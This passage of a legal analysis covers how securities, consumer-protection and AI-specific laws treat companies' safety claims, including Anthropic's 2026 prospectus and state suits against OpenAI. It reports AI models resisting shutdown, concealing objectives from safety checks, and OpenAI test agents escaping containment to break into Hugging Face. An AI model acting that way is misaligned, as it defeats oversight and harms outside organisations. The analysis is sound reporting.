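A result that would be fairly surprising from one batch is much less surprising from the best of five. Readers cannot correct for this unless they know about the other four batches, and the company knows that. It could have avoided the problem by publishing the number of dangerous answers across all 15,000 conversations.

Statement C can leave out some bad results without being misleading. If one reviewer thought a single answer was too relaxed about a sprained ankle and three doctors disagreed, the company would not have to mention it. But if its medical director had advised against the launch because the assistant kept missing heart attacks, the company could not honestly publish statement C without disclosing that advice, even if its chief executive sincerely disagreed.

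It is harder to decide whether the company also has to mention that nobody can fully explain the model. A hospital might assume that the supplier of medical software can trace a bad answer to its cause and correct it, as a bank's programmers can with a wrong fee. The company would reply that the opacity of language models is common knowledge, and that statement C is about risk, not how the software works. This is probably a good answer to a specialist buyer but a weaker one to a frightened member of the public. The company would lose the argument if it had said it "understands exactly how" its assistant reaches its advice.

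### Anthropic's prospectus

A company that wants to sell shares to the American public must file a registration statement with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the financial regulator. The main part of the statement is the prospectus. Anthropic filed its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) on 26 October 2026.

Section 11 of the Securities Act of 1933 lets investors sue if a registration statement "contained an untrue statement of material fact" (quoted by the law firm Gibson Dunn, 2015) or left out a material fact needed to keep its statements from misleading. It also covers omitted facts the company was required to state, so the protection for pure silence in *Macquarie* does not apply. The company issuing the shares is strictly liable, according to Robbins Geller's *The Supreme Court rules on securities issuers’ liability*, so investors need not prove scienter or even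 carelessness. They usually need not prove that they read the document either. Directors and underwriters, the banks that sell the shares, can escape liability by showing that they investigated reasonably and had reasonable grounds for believing the statements. This rule is close to the one Parliament adopted after *Derry v Peek*.

Anthropic supports its claims to take safety seriously partly by pointing to its governance structure, which it presents on the cover of its registration statement as a reflection of its commitment to safe and responsible AI. As a public benefit corporation, it must balance shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people affected by its conduct, and a stated public purpose. A trust whose members have no financial stake in the company can generally choose most of its directors. Anthropic also says it has deployed safeguards to detect and block misuse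 and misbehaviour.

Anthropic's SEC filing devotes about 90 pages to risk. The company tells investors that people inside and outside it fear that advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" if it lacks appropriate safeguards. In other passages quoted in ABC News' *Anthropic's SEC filing devotes 90 pages to risk* (2026), Anthropic warns that AI systems might "take harmful actions independently and at scale without human intervention" and admits its safeguards are "incomplete". It also discloses that in testing its models have shown "attempts to resist shutdown, conceal or manipulate information", according to Direct Message News' *Anthropic's prospectus warns of “existential risks to humanity”* (2026).

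Anthropic warns that its ability to measure alignment may decline because its models have become better at getting round some safety techniques, including by concealing their objectives or behaviour, as Nolan reported. The models also write much of the company's code and do a growing share of its safety research, so a misaligned model could undermine the work meant to detect it.

*Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Anthropic changed its registration statement before the sale. The first amendment, filed on 2 November, added that the company "may imminently meet" its own definition of "dramatically accelerated progress attributable to AI". The definition comes from its Responsible Scaling Policy, which calls for stricter precautions as models become more capable. Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement*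 (2026), filed on 17 November, describes a plan to offer 825 million shares at $70 to $78 each.

The SEC declared the registration statement effective on 18 November, and Anthropic set the price at $83 a share the same day (Anthropic, 2026). Courts judge statements under section 11 as of the effective date, so later discoveries about the models would not make the prospectus untrue. The SEC's declaration does not mean that it checked the safety claims, and Anthropic has to state on the prospectus cover that the SEC has not passed judgment on the document's accuracy. The offering closed on 20 November with 1.127 billion shares sold, worth about $93.5 billion at the offer price (Anthropic, 2026).

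Critics have read the warnings differently. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, argues that Anthropic played down both the danger and its willingness to pay for safety because it wanted to sound like a normal company. Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, objects that harms to other people appear only as possible costs to Anthropic. This is a fair criticism of what a prospectus leaves out, but mostly a complaint about the law, since a prospectus exists to inform investors. Chakravorti proposes a separate public risk statement for everyone else.

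The campaigner Max Tegmark accuses Anthropic of warning about self-improving AI in public while boasting to investors in private that it is a competitive advantage. But the company did not hide this business plan from people buying shares. Mowshowitz found it in the prospectus, along with a warning that Anthropic will lose to its rivals if it fails to carry the plan out.

Mowshowitz's criticism could support a legal claim. In September 2026 Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, put the chance that AI kills all humans within a decade above 10%. He also said that the company does "not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence", according to The State of AI. Amodei, the chief executive, has put the chance that AI destroys humanity at between 10% and 25%. An investor could argue that the sentence "concerns have been raised" is a half-truth because it gives no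 probability, even though two of the people best placed to know hold such views.

On the passages reported so far, a claim that Anthropic hid the danger of catastrophe looks weak. Both estimates were already public and widely reported, so it would be difficult to show that leaving them out misled anyone. They are also personal guesses about AI in general over a period of years, not findings about Anthropic's products. Direct Message News defends the wording against the opposite criticism, pointing out that people who call the sentence a confession ignore its conditions.

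The phrase "may decline" seems more open to challenge. A warning that something could happen may mislead if it has already happened. In 2023 a federal appeals court let investors proceed with claims that Facebook had described the misuse of users' data as only a possibility when it already knew of it. The Supreme Court agreed to review that ruling but dismissed the appeal in 2024 without deciding it. Anthropic avoided this problem when describing its safeguards, which it says "have been and may in the future again be circumvented", but it was less explicit about its ability to measure alignment. An investor could point to the company's audits, in which awareness of a test appeared to influence Claude Mythos 5.2 more often than Claude Opus 5.5, and argue that this ability had already declined by 18 November. Anthropic could reply that its tools had also improved and that the audits had detected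 the awareness.

The investor would also need to have lost money. Section 11 measures damages from the price the investor paid, or from the offer price if that is lower. If someone bought at $83 and the shares were worth $60 when they sued, they could claim up to $23 a share, less any part of the fall that Anthropic proved had another cause. Someone who paid $97.17, the closing price on the first day, and sold at $85 before suing would get nothing.

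Different rules apply to statements outside the registration statement. At the Nasdaq opening bell on 19 November, Amodei said Anthropic would pace its work on AI systems, "taking as long as is necessary to have confidence that they are ...". Direct Message News quotes this as the company's answer to its critics. Because it is a promise about future conduct, a fraud claim would mainly depend on whether Amodei meant it when he said it. NPR's *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?* (2026) reports his remark that an "obsession with safety" is in Anthropic's DNA, which is probably too vague to support any claim.

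Chakravorti notes that Anthropic also warned investors that its public statements about AI risks "may be used against us in litigation". An injured customer's lawyer could try to do this by comparing the company's statement that it tests its models to keep them honest and harmless with the passage on models that conceal their objectives. The comparison would hurt the company's defense most if a salesperson had told the customer that the tests proved the models were honest and harmless.

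## Laws that require evidence before a safety claim

Someone who sues for fraud has to prove what the speaker believed, and that somebody relied on the statement and suffered a loss. Consumer-protection agencies can usually act without proving any of these. In the United States, a company can break the law by making a claim that turns out to be true if it lacked adequate evidence at the time.

### Deception under section 5

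Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act prohibits unfair or deceptive business practices. Only the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can enforce it, although most states have similar laws that let customers sue. Under the agency's 1983 policy, a statement or omission is deceptive if it is likely to mislead consumers acting reasonably and is material, meaning it is likely to affect what they buy or how they use it. The FTC does not have to show that the statement deceived a particular customer, as the advocacy group Free Press (2026) acknowledged in comments to the agency. It also does not have to show that the company meant to deceive anyone.

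The FTC presumes that claims about health and safety are material. If the fictional medical-advice company advertises statement A, "Our assistant is safe", it will not succeed by arguing that buyers did not care. The agency also judges an advertisement by its overall impression, so a correction in small print rarely helps.

### A reasonable basis before speaking

In 1970 the FTC brought a case against the drug company Pfizer over Un-Burn, a sunburn treatment. Pfizer had advertised that Un-Burn anaesthetised the nerves in sunburned skin, but had not run controlled trials. In 1972 the commissioners held that a company needs a reasonable basis for a factual claim about its product before it makes the claim. Buyers cannot sensibly test every product they see advertised, whereas the manufacturer has the equipment and staff to test its product once for everybody. The commissioners nevertheless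 dismissed the complaint against Pfizer.

The evidence an advertiser must hold is called substantiation, and the amount required depends on several factors. In the Pfizer case, the commissioners considered the type of claim and product, the possible consequences if the claim was false, how far consumers would rely on it, and what evidence was available. The FTC's later policy adds the benefits of a truthful claim, the cost of producing the evidence, and the amount that experts in the field consider reasonable. A stationery company that says its pen writes for a mile might need to test only a few dozen pens, since a disappointed customer loses very little. The medical-advice company needs much more evidence, because a user who wrongly trusts the assistant could die.

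None of these factors requires a company to explain how its product works, so an AI developer can substantiate a claim with good tests alone, as drug companies do with trials. But experts have not agreed on how much testing an AI product needs. Crowell & Moring's *FTC Cracks Down on AI Model's AI Detection Claims* (2025) says the standards are still developing and will probably require information about how the model was tested and trained.

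The FTC holds a company to a higher standard when its advertisement says "tests prove" or "studies show", and expects it to have at least the evidence it advertises. A company needs a reasonable basis to claim that "our assistant gives reliable advice", but if it adds that tests prove this, it needs tests good enough for specialists to accept the claim as proven.

In *POM Wonderful v. FTC* (2015), a federal appeals court applied this rule to pomegranate juice. POM had advertised a small study in which people who drank the juice had 30% less arterial plaque, even after a larger study, also funded by POM, found no significant difference overall. The court upheld the FTC's finding that the advertisements were deceptive. An AI developer would mislead people in the same way if it published the one batch of tests in which its system showed no problems and left out the others.

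Statement B cites the 3,000 test conversations as evidence and claims little more than they show. The company must have run the tests competently and have some basis for the word "representative". If it said instead "Tests prove our assistant is safe", those conversations would no longer be enough, because they cannot rule out rare failures.

### Evolv's weapons scanners

Evolv Technologies sells security scanners to schools, hospitals and sports stadiums. People walk through without emptying their pockets, and the system uses low-frequency electromagnetic fields and AI to distinguish weapons from harmless objects. By late 2024, Evolv had scanners in more than 800 schools across 40 states.

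On 26 November 2024 the FTC accused Evolv of deceptive advertising, alleging that the company had claimed its scanners would detect all weapons, ignore harmless belongings, work faster and more accurately than metal detectors, and cut labour costs by 70%. In October 2022 a scanner reportedly missed a seven-inch knife, which someone then used to stab a student. School officials then raised the sensitivity, and the false alarm rate reached 50%. At that rate, a school with 1,000 students would have to search about 500 students without weapons every morning, which would eliminate the promised labour savings.

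Every detector has this trade-off between missed dangers and false alarms, including the emergency filter that might have prevented the chest-pain accident. A company could advertise the detection rate at a detector's most sensitive setting and the false alarm rate at its least sensitive. Both figures would be accurate, but no customer could get both at once. The figures are useful only when both are reported at the same setting.

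The FTC's complaint also concerned a test of the scanners by a university-based centre for spectator safety, which Evolv had advertised as "a trusted, fully independent third party". According to the *Concurring Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson* (2024), the FTC alleged that Evolv had helped design the experiment, worked with the centre to remove negative findings from the report, and sponsored lunches at its conferences. The test results could still be right, but a school might well have trusted them less if it had known this. AI developers that quote outside evaluators face a similar risk.

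Government Technology's *FTC Slams Weapons-Detection Tech Firm Evolv for Marketing* reports that Evolv denied wrongdoing. The company settled, so no court decided whether the allegations were true. The proposed order prohibited Evolv from misrepresenting detection, false alarms, speed, labour costs, test results or any other important aspect of performance. Evolv also had to let certain schools cancel contracts signed between 1 April 2022 and 30 June 2023.

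The order did not require Evolv to refund what schools had already paid. The Supreme Court ruled in 2021 that the FTC could not use section 13(b), the power it relied on against Evolv, to recover money for past violations. Commissioner Melissa Holyoak thought that even the right to cancel went too far, because it amounted to undoing the contracts. Ferguson supported it because it only stopped Evolv from enforcing the contracts in the future, but he called it "on the very edge" of the agency's authority. The FTC can seek refunds in other ways, but they are slower, and it generally cannot fine a company for a first violation of section 5. Developers who exaggerate therefore have less to fear from the FTC than the breadth of the law suggests.

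### Workado's 98%

Workado sold a tool meant to tell whether a person or an AI had written a text, and claimed it was more than 98% accurate on text from programs including ChatGPT and Claude. The FTC alleged in its *Analysis of Proposed Consent Order To Aid Public Comment* (2025) that the tool's model had learned to classify only academic writing, whereas Workado's customers mostly submitted marketing copy. On non-academic text written by AI, the model was right about 53% of the time.

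A small test could have supported the 98% figure. By the rule of three, finding no errors in about 150 randomly chosen texts would have been fairly good evidence of accuracy above 98%, provided the texts were of the kinds that customers submitted, in realistic proportions. Testing only academic essays would not have supported the figure, even with a million of them. A medical developer makes a similar mistake if it tests its assistant on questions from doctors' examinations and advertises the score to patients, who describe their symptoms very differently from an examiner.

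The FTC approved the final order against Workado on 28 August 2025, according to the law firm Frankfurt Kurnit. Workado may not make claims about how well its detection tools work unless it has competent and reliable evidence when it makes them. It must also keep that evidence and email eligible customers about the settlement, the FTC announced. Under the terms the FTC proposed that spring, the evidence must be sufficient in "quantity, quality, and timeliness", and Workado must describe it on its website within a day of making a claim. The FTC can seek more than $50,000 for each violation of a final order like this one.

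### The FTC's actions in 2026

The FTC has since proposed applying section 5 to how developers design their models' answers. It released a draft of its *Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) on 1 July, after President Trump asked it in an executive order to address state AI laws. The commissioners approved the notice 2–0, and the public had until 31 July to comment.

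The FTC's draft starts from the idea that AI companies have presented their systems as giving accurate and objective answers. A company may therefore deceive its users if it secretly steers the answers towards an ideological or other goal. Inside Privacy (2026), a blog by the law firm Covington, explains that the goal could include avoiding liability under a state law. The FTC names Colorado's AI law as one that appears to push companies into altering answers, and argues that federal law overrides such laws where they conflict.

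The draft treats hallucinations, the false answers that models produce because of technical limitations, separately and as generally less concerning. Under this approach, the advice to wait with chest pain would not be deceptive steering, because nobody designed the assistant to give it. The company would still need evidence for any claim that its assistant was safe. If a company, for fear of lawsuits, deliberately made its assistant recommend a hospital more often than the medical evidence justifies, the draft might require it to tell users so prominently. That seems reasonable for a medical product, but it could discourage some useful precautions if companies were unsure which ones they had to disclose.

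Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future and the Electronic Frontier Foundation (2026) objected to the proposed statement on grounds of free speech, the FTC's authority and the attempt to override state law. The Federal Register still listed it as proposed at the end of August 2026. Even a final version would only explain how the FTC interprets section 5, and judges could disagree.

The FTC's investigation of Anthropic and OpenAI is closer to an ordinary substantiation case. The agency began the investigation in summer 2026, and on 14 October it sent each company a civil investigative demand, a kind of subpoena, of more than 50 pages. *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents* (Curi, 2026) reported that the agency asked for documents about security incidents, safeguards and privacy policies, as well as marketing materials. An FTC spokesperson confirmed the subpoenas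 to CBS News (*FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*).

The request for marketing materials matters because many of the incidents happened during testing, before the companies had released the models, and an incident during testing does not by itself deceive a customer. But if a company advertised strong safeguards while it had records of those safeguards failing repeatedly, the FTC could argue that the advertisement lacked a reasonable basis. It would not need to explain why the models behaved as they did.

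On 26 October, the day Anthropic began pitching its shares to investors, the agency also demanded testimony from the company's executives. The spokesperson said that people at other AI companies had received similar demands (Curi, 2026, *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe*). Anthropic warned that the investigation could bring significant costs and changes to the design of its models. A demand for documents or testimony is not an accusation, and the FTC may close the investigation without bringing a case.

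### "Autopilot" and "Full Self-Driving"

A product's name can also be a safety claim. California's Department of Motor Vehicles, which licenses car makers and dealers, accused Tesla of misleading buyers with the names "Autopilot" and "Full Self-Driving Capability". The cars could steer, brake and accelerate on their own in some conditions, but a driver had to keep watching the road. The state's Vehicle Code prohibits licensed sellers from making statements that they know, or with reasonable care should know, are untrue or misleading.

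After a five-day hearing in 2025, an administrative law judge ruled for the California DMV, which adopted the findings on 16 December. The DMV announced that both names were misleading (*DMV Finds Tesla Violated California State Law*, 2025). According to Electrek (2026), the judge wrote that Tesla's choice of names followed "a long but unlawful tradition of intentionally using ambiguity to mislead consumers".

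Tesla had argued that the DMV had known about "Autopilot" since 2014 and "Full Self-Driving" since 2016. A buyer in 2021 would have learned nothing about the car from the regulator's silence, though Tesla might fairly complain that the regulator waited years to act. Tesla also said after the decision that no customer had come forward to complain, but the DMV did not need a customer complaint, just as none is needed under section 5.

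The judge had proposed suspending Tesla's manufacturing and dealer licences for 30 days. The DMV permanently stayed the suspension of the manufacturing licence and gave Tesla 60 days to deal with its use of "Autopilot", according to California DMV's *Tesla Takes Corrective Action to Avoid DMV Suspension*. On 17 February 2026 the department decided that Tesla had done enough to avoid a suspension of its sales. The Associated Press' *California regulators decide not to suspend Tesla sales in the state* (2026) reports that Tesla had stopped using "Autopilot" in its Californian marketing and added "supervised" to "Full Self-Driving".

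Tesla did not have to change how the cars drove or explain the software behind them. Changing the name satisfied the regulator fairly cheaply, but it did nothing for people who had already bought a car under the old name. On 16 October 2026 a federal appeals court also threw out an order that had allowed Californian customers to sue Tesla as a group over its self-driving claims, according to Claims Journal's *Appeals Court Blocks Class Actions Over Tesla's Self-Driving Claims* (2026). For a customer suing alone, a lawyer may cost more than the claim is worth.

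### False information in the European Union

The EU's Unfair Commercial Practices Directive (2005/29/EC) covers what businesses tell consumers before, during and after a sale. Article 6 prohibits misleading actions, which are practices that contain false information, or whose overall presentation is likely to deceive the average consumer even if every fact is correct. The practice must also be likely to lead the consumer to a decision they would not otherwise have made, such as signing up for a subscription. Article 6 expressly covers a product's risks and test results, so it applies to both statement A and statement B.

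Article 7 prohibits leaving out important information that the average consumer needs for an informed decision, or hiding it in unclear language. If the medical-advice company knew that its assistant often missed heart attacks described in slang, it would probably have to disclose this. It is less clear whether the company would have to disclose that nobody can fully explain the model, since most people choosing a medical assistant would care more about how often it is wrong.

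Under Article 12, courts or authorities must be able to require a business to prove its factual claims where appropriate. If the business provides too little evidence or none, they may treat the claim as inaccurate. An authority that doubted statement A could therefore demand the test results without first finding a dangerous answer itself. Unlike the American rule, Article 12 does not expressly require the business to have the evidence before making the claim, so a company might still be able to support a claim with later tests.

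Two rulings by the European Court of Justice confirm that care and good faith do not excuse false information. *CHS Tour Services* (case C-435/11), decided on 19 September 2013, concerned Team4 Travel, an Austrian agency that sold skiing holidays to British school groups. Its brochure described certain hotels as "exclusive", meaning no other agency could offer them on the same dates. Team4 had checked that the hotels had no competing bookings, and its contracts prohibited the hotels from giving the rooms to anyone else without its consent. Some hotels nevertheless made rooms available to a rival, CHS, which asked the Austrian courts to stop Team4 from using the claim.

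The lower courts found for Team4 because it had acted with professional diligence, the standard of care that the directive expects of a business. The European Court held that a practice is unfair if it meets all the conditions of Article 6, and that a court does not have to consider how careful the business was. Team4's claim about what the hotels would do was false because the hotels broke their contracts.

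*UPC Magyarország* (C-388/13), decided on 16 April 2015, concerned a Hungarian cable company, UPC, that gave a customer the wrong end date for a period already paid for. The customer relied on that date to cancel without paying twice, but ended up paying roughly €18 for about an extra month. The Hungarian consumer authority fined UPC about €85. UPC argued that it had made one clerical error affecting one person. The court ruled that giving wrong information to a single consumer can be a misleading practice, even if the error was unintentional and the customer could have found the right date elsewhere.

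AI developers have reason to worry about both cases. An engineer may test an assistant for months and sincerely believe that it never misses a heart attack, but if the company advertises this and the assistant misses one, the advertisement is false. The UPC ruling might also cover what an assistant tells customers about itself. Suppose a user asks whether doctors have checked its advice on chest pain, and it wrongly answers yes. The company could argue that it never approved that answer, but UPC presumably never approved the wrong date either. The European Court has not settled this question for chatbots.

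Authorities can prohibit a misleading practice without proving loss, intention or negligence. Member states set the fines, but when several national authorities act together against a widespread violation, the maximum fine must be at least 4% of the company's annual turnover in the countries concerned. The directive protects only consumers, so a hospital would have to use separate EU rules on misleading advertising to businesses. Those rules also let authorities demand evidence.

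### California's rule on catastrophic risk

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, is narrower than these consumer laws and applies directly to AI developers. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025, and it came into force on 1 January 2026. It covers developers of frontier models, which the act defines as general-purpose models trained with more than 10^26 calculations. These developers may not make a "materially false or misleading statement" about catastrophic risk from their models or how they manage that risk. Those with annual revenue above $500 million also may not mislead people about whether they follow their published safety frameworks.

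A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also be of a listed kind, such as a model helping someone make a biological weapon, carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or escaping its developer's control. The chest-pain accident falls well outside this definition, as do most everyday safety claims about chatbots.

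The ban does not apply to a statement that was both "reasonable under the circumstances" and made "in good faith". If a developer's managers sincerely believe that their model cannot help anyone build a weapon, but never tested it, their statement is honest but probably not reasonable. If the tests looked reassuring but the managers privately distrusted them, the statement may have appeared reasonable but was not made in good faith.

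This exception makes sense for predictions about events that have never happened. A developer cannot measure how often catastrophes occur the way Waymo measures crashes, and if every mistaken prediction broke the law, companies would have a strong reason to say as little as possible. But the exception also means that the state's lawyers have to argue about what was reasonable in a field with few settled standards. Developers that publish their evidence and doubts along with their conclusions will find it easier to defend themselves.

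Only California's attorney general can seek penalties, which depend on the severity of the violation and are capped at $1 million each. Smaller developers are subject to the ban, but only large ones can be fined. One million dollars is about 0.001% of the value of the shares sold in Anthropic's public offering. The publicity would probably hurt a large company more than the fine, unless the state could prove a great many violations.

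The attorney general does not appear to have brought a case under the false-statement rule. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53 by releasing a coding model without safeguards that its own framework required. OpenAI denied the accusation.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The version that legislators passed in 2025 prohibited large developers from "knowingly" making false or materially misleading statements in or about their required safety documents, which would have excused a developer that carelessly made a false statement but believed it. Amendments in 2026 brought the act much closer to SB 53, apparently including California's ban and its exception. New York can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and more for later ones.

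The table compares how far honesty and care protect a company whose statement was false or unsupported.

| Rule | Honest belief | Careful checking |
|---|---|---|
| Common-law fraud | Usually a defence | Helps to prove honesty |
| FTC: false claim | No defence | No defence |
| FTC: claim without substantiation | No defence | A defence if the evidence was adequate before the claim |
| California vehicle advertising | No defence if the seller was careless | A defence |
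| EU, Article 6 | No defence | No defence |
| SB 53 | A defence only if the statement was also reasonable | A defence only if the developer was also honest |

Suppose the medical-advice company tests its assistant thoroughly, believes the results and advertises that it "always sends people with heart-attack symptoms to hospital". After the accident, a fraud claim would almost certainly fail. The FTC could still call the advertisement false, and could also say that no amount of ordinary testing substantiates "always". A French or German authority could prohibit the advertisement regardless of how much care the company had taken.

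## The 2026 lawsuits over what AI companies said about safety

At least eleven American states sued OpenAI in 2026, mostly for telling people that its products were safe when it allegedly knew they were not. Four advocacy groups sued OpenAI and its main rivals because the companies' executives have called AI dangerous but keep building it. None of these cases has gone to trial, so claims about what the companies knew are still allegations, except for a few facts the companies have admitted.

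### Reassurances to parents and patients

Florida sued first, on 1 June. Its lawyers began with a screenshot from ChatGPT's parental controls page, which claimed the product was "Built with safety in mind", and replied "Not so", Orlando Weekly reported. The state is suing five OpenAI companies and chief executive Sam Altman, whom it wants to hold personally liable. It relies mainly on Florida's Deceptive and Unfair Trade Practices Act, which resembles section 5 of the FTC Act. It also claims negligence, fraudulent misrepresentation, and product liability for defective design and missing warnings, according to PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026).

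The state's lawyers set OpenAI's public statements against evidence that they say contradicts them.

| OpenAI's statement | What Florida alleges |
|---|---|
| "Built with safety in mind" (parental controls page) | Children can use ChatGPT without linking their account to a parent's |
| "always-on teen safety protections" (LinkedIn advertisement) | Researchers posing as teenagers got brief warnings, then detailed plans for drug use and self-injury |
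| Safety is "core to our mission" (company website) | OpenAI cut months of planned safety tests on its GPT-4o model to about a week |
| "team of Ph.D. level experts in your pocket" (Altman, on GPT-5) | ChatGPT invented court cases and gave wrong tax advice |

OpenAI did not immediately respond to the Associated Press, whose report Fortune published as *Florida sues OpenAI and CEO Sam Altman over allegations of marketing ChatGPT* (2026). In court, OpenAI should find "core to our mission" the easiest to defend because it describes the company's purpose. A judge might also treat Altman's line about experts as puffery.

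The advertisement to parents is more specific. Many parents would take "always-on" to mean that the protections work for their child without anyone switching them on. The Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026) alleges that the free version of ChatGPT does not check ages at all, so it might treat a 14-year-old as an adult. OpenAI can reply that it began estimating users' ages from their behaviour in January 2026. The two sides could then test how often the estimate is wrong without having to explain the model. OpenAI can also object that the researchers who posed as teenagers published their results in August 2025, a month before it introduced parental controls.

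To get an order against OpenAI, Florida does not have to prove that the company knew a statement was misleading. The state also wants penalties of up to $10,000 per violation, and for those it must show that OpenAI knew or should have known. The fraud claim requires scienter.

Most of Florida's evidence comes from published studies and news reports, which may show that a statement was misleading but are weaker evidence of what people at OpenAI believed. The launch of GPT-4o in May 2024 is more useful for showing that. The state alleges that OpenAI moved the launch to the day before a Google announcement and overruled safety staff who wanted more time. "We basically failed at the process," an employee said, in a passage quoted by PPC Land. Florida also cites OpenAI's admission in April 2025 that GPT-4o's answers had become "overly supportive but disingenuous".

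These facts are awkward for OpenAI, but a hurried test in 2024 does not prove the company knew it was misleading parents about controls it introduced more than a year later. Florida will have to connect what particular people knew with what the company was saying at the time.

The health allegations most resemble the fictional chest-pain accident. Florida alleges that OpenAI's social media posts encouraged people to manage their healthcare with ChatGPT but did not mention that it can be wrong. The state cites a study by Andrew Bean and colleagues in which two people described the symptoms of a subarachnoid haemorrhage, a dangerous bleed around the brain, in very similar words. The AI told one to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

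The Florida Attorney General uses the study to argue that people who consult AI get the wrong diagnosis as often as people who diagnose themselves. This slightly understates what the models can do. When the researchers gave the models full case descriptions, the models identified a relevant condition about 95% of the time. Members of the public using the same models did so in fewer than 35% of cases, partly because they left out important symptoms. OpenAI could point out that the models in the study are now old and that users caused some of the errors. But a company that advertises to the public should expect users to leave out symptoms, and the 95% figure would mislead a patient who took it as the chance of getting the right answer at home.

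OpenAI can also point to ChatGPT's notice that it can make mistakes. As with the fictional assistant, a court would have to decide whether such a general notice is enough.

### Nine more states

On 14 October, Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia filed separate suits against OpenAI, using the same lawyers and long identical passages. Texas filed its own suit on 23 October. According to Bernard and Hendrix, the eight states mainly accuse OpenAI of making unfounded claims of safety, particularly to parents. The states also argue that OpenAI falsely presented ChatGPT as trustworthy and reliable, and that whistleblowers had warned the company of the dangers.

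The states accuse OpenAI of maintaining a façade of safety that included its nonprofit status, the 12+ and 13+ age ratings it claimed for its app, and a pledge to devote more computing power to safety research. The pledge is presumably OpenAI's July 2023 promise to devote 20% of the computing power it had secured by then to research on controlling AI much smarter than people. A court could check this promise against the company's records, though even a broken promise was fraudulent only if OpenAI never intended to keep it. The court would find it much harder to decide what OpenAI's nonprofit status implied to a parent choosing an app.

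The judges will apply different state laws, and a ruling in Kansas will not bind a court in Montana, so OpenAI could win in one state and lose in another over the same statement. Iowa also brought a claim over OpenAI's testing of autonomous agents, AI systems that carry out tasks without step-by-step instructions. A month later, California made such testing the centre of its own suit.

### California and the attack on Hugging Face

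OpenAI has acknowledged that in July 2026 agents running on its experimental models escaped its test environment and broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued on 16 November. The legal argument depends more on what OpenAI had said about its tests than on how the agents escaped and broke in.

According to California Attorney General Bonta's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, OpenAI had assured the public that it strictly controlled and constantly oversaw its experimental tests, that its monitoring was robust, and that its test environments were secure enough to contain the models. Bonta alleges that in the weeks before the attack, the company nevertheless ignored or missed signs that agents had escaped and were misusing other organisations' resources. OpenAI itself says it learned that it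 had lost control only when Hugging Face told it, days later.

The suit brings claims against OpenAI under California's Unfair Competition Law and for public nuisance. The law prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, and it treats a practice as fraudulent if it is likely to deceive the public, whatever the company intended. A public nuisance is an unreasonable interference with a right that the whole community shares. The state can win the nuisance claim without proving that OpenAI made a false statement.

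Bonta calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" but also alleges that OpenAI's models "do not behave predictably". These allegations are consistent. If OpenAI knew that its models sometimes took destructive or deceptive steps to finish a task, it could foresee an escape without knowing which weakness the agents would find or which company they would attack.

The state also objects that, during experiments, OpenAI omits or removes safeguards that it includes in its public models. OpenAI can reasonably answer that researchers cannot find out how well a model hacks if the model refuses to try. But removing the safeguards makes it more important to keep the model contained.

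OpenAI said in a statement to CNBC that it had published a technical report, commissioned an independent one, told the affected organisations and strengthened its safeguards (quoted in Smalley, 2026, *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents*). It complained that California was singling it out "over a challenge that's been identified by every major AI lab".

These measures may persuade a judge that a strict order is unnecessary, but they came after the attack and cannot make an earlier assurance true. The complaint about being singled out is also a weak defence to the deception claim. Even if other laboratories lost control of their agents, that would not show that OpenAI constantly oversaw its own, and Ford's argument that nobody made a better windscreen failed. The complaint may even help the state, because a challenge that every major laboratory has identified is easier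 to call foreseeable. It is more useful against the nuisance claim, where a court may compare OpenAI's precautions with those a reasonable laboratory would have taken.

### Why procedures are easier to check than behaviour

Suppose the fictional medical-advice company publishes two more claims: "Our assistant rarely misses an emergency" and "A doctor reviews every suspected emergency within ten minutes, day and night."

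A lawyer trying to disprove the claim that emergencies were rarely missed would need an agreed meaning of "rarely", a fair sample of conversations and reviewers who can recognise an emergency. One bad answer to the user with chest pain would not be enough. The claim about doctors is much easier to check, because the lawyer can ask for the staff rota. If no doctor worked between midnight and six, the claim was false every night, even if no patient was harmed.

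The rota also helps to prove what the company knew, because somebody at the company wrote it. A developer can sincerely say that nobody knew how its model would respond to an unusual question, but it can hardly say that nobody knew whether it had a night shift. It also can't blame the model's opacity or call the claim an opinion, because whether the rota includes a doctor is a fact that doesn't depend on how the model works.

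California's highest court relied on similar reasoning in *Kasky v. Nike*, decided on 2 May 2002. In the 1990s, critics accused Nike of letting its contractors mistreat factory workers in Asia. Nike replied in press releases and letters that the workers received legal wages and had safe conditions. Marc Kasky, a Californian, sued under the Unfair Competition Law, and Nike argued that the First Amendment protected its statements as part of a public debate. The court held four to three that the statements were commercial speech, which has less protection. One reason was that Nike could readily check facts about its own operations. The parties settled in 2003, before any court decided whether the statements were true. OpenAI may argue that its statements about laboratory tests also belong to a public debate, and California will presumably cite this case in reply.

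Some of the assurances that California attributes to OpenAI are easier to check than others. "Constant oversight" is mostly a claim about procedure, and access records could show who was watching the agents and when. "Strict control" could mean either that the precautions were strict or that they worked. Whether a test environment is secure depends partly on what the models can do, so that claim is hard to check for some of the same reasons as a claim about the models' behaviour. OpenAI's exact words and when it published them will matter a lot, because the complaint's introduction only paraphrases the assurance of strict control.

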